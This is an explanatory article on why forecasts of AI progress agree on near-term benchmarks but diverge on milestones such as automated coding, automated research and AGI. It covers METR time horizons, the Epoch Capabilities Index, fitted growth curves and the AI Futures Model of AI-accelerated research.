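# How forecasts of AI progress diverge across near-term and long-term milestones

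## What is being forecast, and what it means for forecasts to diverge

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of capability or effect, called milestones. Some milestones are modest and near-term, such as a given score on a test by next December. Others are further off, such as AI that could replace a company's software engineers, AI that could run AI research without people, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters who expect similar progress over the coming year often disagree by years, sometimes decades, about when AI will reach the later milestones.

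Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026, each estimated that the length of software task an AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. They nearly agreed on the current pace, but Kokotajlo gave even odds that the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive by mid-2028, and Lifland by mid-2030. An AI qualifies as an AC if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

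The half-month difference in doubling time explains little of that two-year gap. Kokotajlo's median requirement for AC was an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person a year. In April 2026 the best model managed about 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, reaching that requirement would take a little over ten doublings. That is about 41 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 47 at Lifland's, a difference of five or six months. At Kokotajlo's rate, AC would arrive in the second half of 2029, more than a year after the date he gave, so he presumably expects the doublings to speed up.

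Groups of forecasters show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. Their median dates for AI reaching eight hours, less than two doublings further on, were 2030, 2028 and 2037.

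### The order of milestones

Forecasters usually put the milestones in this order:

| Milestone | Usual meaning | What would settle a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model's result on a fixed set of tasks | A published score on a set date |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | A published measurement on a set date |
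| Automated coding (AC) | See above | A judgement about what a company would choose |
| Automated research (Superhuman AI Researcher, SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | A judgement about what a company would choose |
| AGI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI, TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A judgement about "virtually all" |
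| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI vastly better than humans | A judgement about "vastly" |
| Economic transformation | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, often put at a tenfold acceleration of growth | Economic statistics, after a delay |

Time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded around half the time at software tasks that would take an engineer about five hours. The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's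 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

Anyone can check a forecast of these two numbers at the end of a year, provided the evaluators keep publishing. The same is true of forecasts of company revenue and public opinion polls. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a one-year survey that covers both, along with benchmark scores. The milestones from AC down in the table are harder to check. No company is likely to dismiss its engineers just to test whether AC has arrived, so its arrival will be a matter of opinion, and people outside the company will have the least evidence.

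Forecasters can leave less to opinion by defining a milestone in advance. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies the missing definition so that the prediction can be proved true or false. Its author estimates about a 6% chance that AI meets that definition by then. He also regrets that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders judge the forecast before early 2027.

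The checkable milestones also do not show exactly how close the later ones are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every METR measurement through 2028 and still disagree about how close AC is.

### Median, mode and distribution

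Forecasters who are unsure of a date, as all of them are, spread probability over many dates. The result is a distribution, and any single date quoted from it is a summary. Lifland and colleagues published theirs for AC in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
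| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ by five months in the first column, a little over two years in the middle column, which holds the medians, and forty years in the third. Someone could make the disagreement look larger or smaller, without misreporting either forecast, by choosing which column to cite.

All three distributions stretch much further to the right than to the left because AC cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project also attributed this shape to growth in computing power and the research workforce slowing the further ahead one projects, which spreads late arrivals over more years. In a distribution of this shape, the mode, or single most likely year, usually comes before the median. A forecaster may therefore think 2027 is the most likely year and still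 think the milestone will more likely than not come later. Forecasters can also give the probability that a milestone will arrive by a given year. Halstead's view of AC can be summarized as "even odds by January 2029", "60% by January 2030" or "one chance in ten of waiting past 2050".

Press coverage of *AI 2027* confused these summaries. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed their prediction back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the articles compared an old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new model with every parameter set to its median. Setting every parameter to its median does not generally give the median of the model's outputs. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's parameters.

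Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than the coverage suggested. His median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. The project treats a bare year as its midpoint, so the delay is about two and a half years. It looks like three and a half years if measured from the scenario's date of 2027.

The authors admit that they had given their old medians little prominence, which did not make this easy for reporters. They have also described the scenario in different ways. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland said that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. At its launch, co-author Scott Alexander compared it to an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning that events would probably go more slowly. Both can be right, because the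 medians moved while the team wrote. By publication, Kokotajlo's had moved later, to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, so 2027 was a mode rather than a median.

Dates also depend on what the forecaster assumes. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another does or does not happen. The August figures in the table are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors had earlier left this unclear, and that some of them had been making the assumption while their documentation implied the opposite. A forecaster who agrees with them entirely about the technology but expects regulation to slow development could still give a later date.

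### Four sources of a gap

If two people give medians ten years apart for the same milestone, on the same assumptions, the gap can have four different causes.

Forecasters may mean different things by a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The report defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that do most professions as well as a typical human. One person's forecasts can also refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's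 history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 estimate for a "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several more end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, from AI taking over AI research to human extinction.

Agreeing on definitions would remove gaps of this kind. But Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

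Some of the remaining disagreement is about the present, such as the current level of uplift, the factor by which AI makes people more productive. For coding, METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple extrapolation in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of AC. Kokotajlo assumes a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 at AC, so his starting point of 2 leads to May 2028. With the same assumptions, starting from 4 gives about September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Disagreement about current uplift, which nobody has measured well, can therefore shift the forecast by more than two and a half years.

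In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam more broadly disputes estimates of what AI can do now. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. A reader who accepts this already disagrees with the AI Futures Project about current AI, before the date of any forecast arrives.

Forecasters who agree on where AI is now may still expect different rates of progress. One might expect time horizons to double every four months, as Kokotajlo did in April, and another every seven months, which is near the pace Cotra cites for 2019 to 2025. Their predictions differ by about 25% after three months, which measurement noise can easily hide, but by a factor of 2.4 after a year and more than 14 after three years. Predictions can stay close for longer if the forecasters disagree about the shape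 of the curve, because superexponential growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before, can look like a steady exponential for a long while. Lifland and colleagues report that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the growth in time horizons will be.

Forecasts diverge, finally, because people disagree about what happens after a milestone. Once AI can do the coding, or the research, some expect it to speed up its own improvement so much that the later milestones follow within months. Others expect experiments, chips or slow-moving institutions to limit the pace. Views on this need not match views on when the milestone itself will arrive. In January 2026 Lifland put AC about a year and a half later than the project's model did with his own parameters, because he distrusted the model. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because he thought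 it left out ways in which AI would speed up chip-making and the wider economy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, so which of them had "shorter timelines" depended on the milestone. The commenter had first described his views differently, then corrected himself after looking at his own numbers. Some small gaps between forecasters are no bigger than this kind of variation in how one forecaster reports his own views.

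Forecasts have even more room to diverge on how AI capabilities will translate into economic effects. Sarma and colleagues give two examples, either of which could be the better guide. The productivity gains from electrification took two to four decades to reach American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

Only the last two sources, the expected rate of progress and the aftermath, produce forecasts that agree at first and diverge later. If two people disagree about the present, their forecasts differ from the start. Different definitions can look like a later divergence, but the difference disappears when both people answer the same question.

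Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have since moved much closer together. In November 2026, after METR published an estimate of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi also moved his forecast earlier after reading METR's estimate, but still put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%.

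Do people who disagree about AGI agree about the next year or two, or do their short-term forecasts already differ? Where their forecasts diverge later, how can we measure the divergence and trace it to a cause? And can we use early evidence to tell which of them is right?

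## Trend curves fitted to the same measurements

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to draw a curve through past measurements and extend it. People who accept the same measurements can still choose different curves. The shapes of the curves and the size of the measurement errors determine how long their forecasts stay close.

### From tasks to trends

Each of METR's time horizons comes from a fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

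p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a probability. If a task takes a human time h, the model's probability of success is 50%. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h multiplied by e^(−1.39/β). A model whose success rate declines gradually can therefore have a long 50% horizon and a short 80% one.

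A horizon averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

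METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on that scale means exponential growth. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the series with a larger suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 instead of 14 that take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts:

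| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of the last column uses their old estimates.)

These differences compound over a long extrapolation. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Extending that to the end of 2027 with the 197-day doubling time gives about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The 89-day doubling time gives about 2,600 hours, well over a working year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains how she forecast the leading horizon for the end of 2026 in January. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and she raised her median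 to 24 in case the recent, faster pace was real.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the slope. The new suite lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March, so some of the January figures are out of date.

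Errors in the human experts' completion times seem to matter less for the slope. METR treats the average time of the successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and some had no successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the results, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope would stay the same if the error multiplied every horizon by the same factor, but it would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule that out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

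Another problem is the use of human time as a scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Leading models made most of the easier gain between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2024, and most of the harder one in about a year after that. The recent speed-up therefore looks larger when measured by difficulty than it does on METR's chart.

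### The ECI trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human time altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

The slope α differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the researchers could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They could then compare an old model with a new one even if the two had never been tested on the same benchmark.

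The calculation uses no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues also found that capability tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). By their conversion formula, this rate multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Their extrapolation to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks even if the linear trend is assumed to hold.

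Epoch publishes the index on a different scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports an overall score of 166 on that scale for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Here too, performance varies by domain. Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

Estimates of the current slope differ somewhat. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is only weak evidence that progress has sped up slightly, because OpenAI's version is not the same index.

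### Three shapes

Forecasters mostly argue about three ways of extending the trend line. Let h₀ be the horizon today, T the current doubling time, and t the time from now.

- Exponential: h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T). Every doubling takes T.
- Superexponential: h(t) = h₀ · (1 − t/t*)^(−k), where t* = T/(1 − r) and k = ln 2 / ln(1/r). Each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took.
- Sigmoid: h(t) = h₀ · K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t/T)). Growth begins at almost the exponential's pace and levels off at K times today's horizon.

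The superexponential formula reaches infinity at a finite time, t*. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, t* is 40 months away. Models of AI progress often treat r, the rate at which doubling times shrink, as an uncertain parameter.

METR compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which is a superexponential curve, using AI models up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects the sigmoid, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because the early part of a sigmoid looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any estimate of a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

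### How long the curves stay together

An invented example shows how slowly the evidence would accumulate. Suppose one forecaster expects exponential growth and another a sigmoid with a ceiling at 100 times today's horizon. After n doublings of the exponential, the sigmoid equals the exponential multiplied by 100/(99 + 2ⁿ). It is 6.5% lower after three doublings and 56% lower after seven.

Suppose also that a measured horizon is within a factor of two of the true one 95% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, that is a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of ln 2/1.96, or about 0.35. (This σ is unrelated to the function σ above.)

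The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one curve than under the other. If the curves are Δ apart on the logarithmic scale, one measurement is expected to give a log likelihood ratio of Δ²/2σ² in favour of whichever curve is correct. Taking the exponential of that number turns it back into an ordinary ratio. At four months per doubling:

| Doublings | Months | Sigmoid below exponential by | Likelihood ratio |
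|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6.5% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 13% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 20 | 24% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 24 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 7 | 28 | 56% | 15 |

Someone who thought the two curves equally likely would move from 50% to about 50.5% with a ratio of 1.02, and to about 94% with a ratio of 15. So a year of progress is almost useless as a test of which curve is right, and a useful test takes more than two years.

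Those are typical values, and a single measurement can fit the wrong curve better. This would happen 46% of the time after three doublings and about 12% of the time after seven.

Forecasters would have more than one measurement by then. If they had one at each doubling, all with independent errors, the combined ratio after seven doublings would be about 56 rather than 15. The true ratio would be lower than 56 because METR tests successive models on many of the same tasks, and a badly chosen or badly timed task affects several measurements at once.

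The wait also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were ten times today's horizon, a single measurement would give a ratio of nearly 30 after four doublings, or 16 months. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's horizon, everything in the table would happen about 13 months later. A forecast that assumes a distant ceiling can therefore fit every measurement for years.

Superexponential growth would be detectable sooner. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would be about 30% above the exponential after a year and more than double it after 18 months. A single measurement at 18 months would give a ratio of about 14. Smaller accelerations would take longer to detect, and forecasters would also have to agree on the current doubling time, which the example assumes they know exactly. In practice, a forecaster who sees a horizon above the trend line can fit a steeper exponential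 instead of a superexponential curve.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for a sigmoid in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and first fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data had an inflection point far in the future.

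They also proposed a more elaborate model, because they suspected that two different technologies lay behind the trend. Developers improved the underlying language models by using more data and making them larger. Then, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they trained models to reason through a problem step by step. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of the two:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

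The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Each component depends on the release date through a link function, for which Ge and colleagues tried a sigmoid, an exponential and a flexible spline. With sigmoid links, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless developers found another advance as large as reasoning.

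The paper compares the fits by their mean squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two components, sigmoid links | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, spline links | 512 |
| Two components, exponential links | 2,875 |

The sigmoids do better, but the comparison favours them. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model, but the table measures errors in the horizon itself. A 10% error is 18 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon and under a minute for GPT-4, so the few most recent models determine the result. The single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that their two-component model has more parameters than METR's line, and that they tested every curve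 on the data they used to fit it.

A theorem that Ge and colleagues prove in the paper suggests another problem. A product of several sigmoids, with inflection points spread evenly over time, grows exponentially until the first inflection point and flattens out after the last. In between, its growth rate falls steadily, so doublings should take longer, but METR's doubling times have been getting shorter. The two-component model can still fit the data because its reasoning component starts partway through and adds to the horizon's growth. The model therefore attributes the recent speed-up to the arrival of reasoning, and it depends on that effect fading.

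The authors claim only that a plateau is a plausible alternative. They say the data alone cannot rule out either view, and that forecasters should check later which model did better. Their two-component model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge. Forecasts that agree now and diverge later don't usually come with such an explicit date.

### What later models showed

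The single sigmoid has already failed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed in early June 2025. METR's original suite put OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, at 109, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June, with a ceiling of around 200. On the same suite, METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its tracker in December 2025 and which is not among the paper's 15 models. That estimate was weak evidence by itself because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours on the newer suite. The newer suite gives higher figures, 55% higher for GPT-5, but raising the ceiling by 55% only brings it to about five hours.

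The two-component model is harder to judge. Its forecast should have diverged from METR's long-run trend in roughly July 2026. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer suite and doubling every seven months gives about ten and a half hours for that date, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February. Both curves were too low before they were due to diverge, and the long-run exponential did no better than the two-component model.

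The model's ceiling should be around twice its mid-2026 level, because the reasoning component would have been halfway to its maximum then. On the newer suite, that ceiling is about 20 hours. METR's tracker has carried a warning since 8 May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR could not have used that suite to tell whether horizons levelled off at the ceiling or passed it.

Anyone who still expects a sigmoid can refit it to the newer models and get a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. The February curves put the ceiling in the wrong place, but a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would have produced much the same measurements so far.

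### Evidence of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves in a better way, by measuring how well each one predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured its errors on later models. It then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

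Epoch compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, which for METR's data means the time horizon grows exponentially. Others included a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that get steadily steeper. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

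On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 rather than following a single line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the curves that steepen over time also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

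WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

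These results are evidence against the view that AI has simply continued along its pre-2024 trend. They help much less in choosing between forecasts for the 2030s, because a new, faster line and a curve that keeps steepening can both explain a speed-up in 2024 but lead to very different dates for distant milestones. None of Epoch's eight curves has a ceiling, though the bent line could turn downwards. A six-month test would hardly have detected a distant ceiling anyway, because in the example above the sigmoid is less than 2% below the exponential after six months.

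Reasoning models are also consistent with either side's forecast. If developers sped up progress by finding a better way to train models, the faster trend may continue as long as they can keep improving that method. If they did it by rapidly increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning, progress should slow once that is a large share of the total, because multiplying it further becomes expensive. Ge and colleagues' plateau and Epoch's faster line both begin with the arrival of reasoning models, but they differ on whether its effect lasts.

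### Where the measurements give out

METR's measurements became less precise just when they were most useful for choosing between curves. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to limit the estimate from above. Timothy Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

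An interval from 5 to 66 hours is much wider than the factor of two in the worked example. With errors that large, a single measurement after seven doublings would give a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 15. Starting from 12 hours, the exponential would by then have reached about 1,500 hours and the sigmoid about 680, both far longer than the 30 or so hours that people took on the hardest tasks in METR's suite.

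Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. METR had already cut back on timing by January, when it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Any errors in those estimates would affect the part of the chart where the curves separate.

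In May 2026, METR's new chart put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours, and some commentators took this as a sign that AI had broken away from the trend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software tasks. He added that Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI, which draws on a wider range of tests. The same model could therefore seem to support superexponential growth on METR's chart and a linear trend on the ECI.

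METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks with answers a computer can check.

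Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two forecasters could agree that METR's exponential trend will continue and still disagree about how much of AI research consists of tasks like these.

Naam also compares horizons inferred from the ECI with work inside AI companies, and calculates that at 80% success they are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observes when its staff use the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the ECI implied a horizon of about 27 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks.

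The choice of success rate accounts for part of that gap, because the same records can show rapid progress at one success rate and very little at another. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Under METR's formula, these figures roughly correspond to a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each horizon estimate uses only two data points, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

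Forecasters also do not all have the same data. METR's November study of Anthropic's progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the recent acceleration on the ECI is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. He grants that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. People inside the companies may therefore see a change in the trend months before anyone outside can.

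## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters model one cause of AI progress directly, which a curve fitted to past progress does not do. AI companies improve their systems through research, and those systems now do part of that research, so better AI should bring further improvements sooner. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback is and what will limit it. The disagreement has very little effect on one-year forecasts but can change ten-year forecasts enormously.

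### Inside the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead base their dates on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which projects AI progress from today's systems to superintelligence. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. Its calculation has five main steps.

The first is to put all progress on one scale, effective compute (E):

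E = C · S

C is the computing power used in training, and S is software efficiency. A company can double E by using twice as many chips or by finding training methods that need half as many.

The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute an AC requires. In the December 2025 version, this estimate was based on time horizons and used four inputs: today's horizon, the current doubling time, the horizon an AC would need, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. The model measures each doubling by the effective compute it takes, not by months. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster, so the horizon doubles in less calendar time even when every doubling is equally hard.

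The third step is the automation of coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as E grows. By default the curve would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite point, and from there AI can do all the coding. The model adds up human and AI labour on each task i to get Gᵢ, and combines the tasks:

L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Because ρ is negative, extra work on one task hardly makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks almost instantly and the human programmers all move to the remaining 10%, total coding labour, L, rises by a factor of 1/0.1^1.5, or about 32.

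Research speeds up by much less than that. Twice as many programmers working side by side do not finish twice as fast, so the model raises L to a power of about 0.5, which turns 32 into 5.6. It then combines this figure, L′, with K, the contribution of computing power for experiments:

X = (a · K^r + (1 − a) · L′^r)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.155

X is the rate at which the company gets experiments done, and a is the weight on computing power. If computing power and coding labour had equal weight and K stayed fixed, X would rise by a factor of only about 2.2. Even unlimited coding labour would speed research up by a finite amount, for which the model's 90% interval runs from 2 times to 201 times.

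The fourth step is research taste (T), the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI's taste improves steadily with the logarithm of E, and AI replaces the human researchers it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly at first, when AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster later. The model reaches SAR when AI matches the best human researchers, and superintelligence is further along the same scale.

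Better research finally raises software efficiency, which raises E and starts the cycle again:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, T · X / S^β. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time S doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the same growth rate. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If computing power and X stay fixed, growth speeds up when m is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller.

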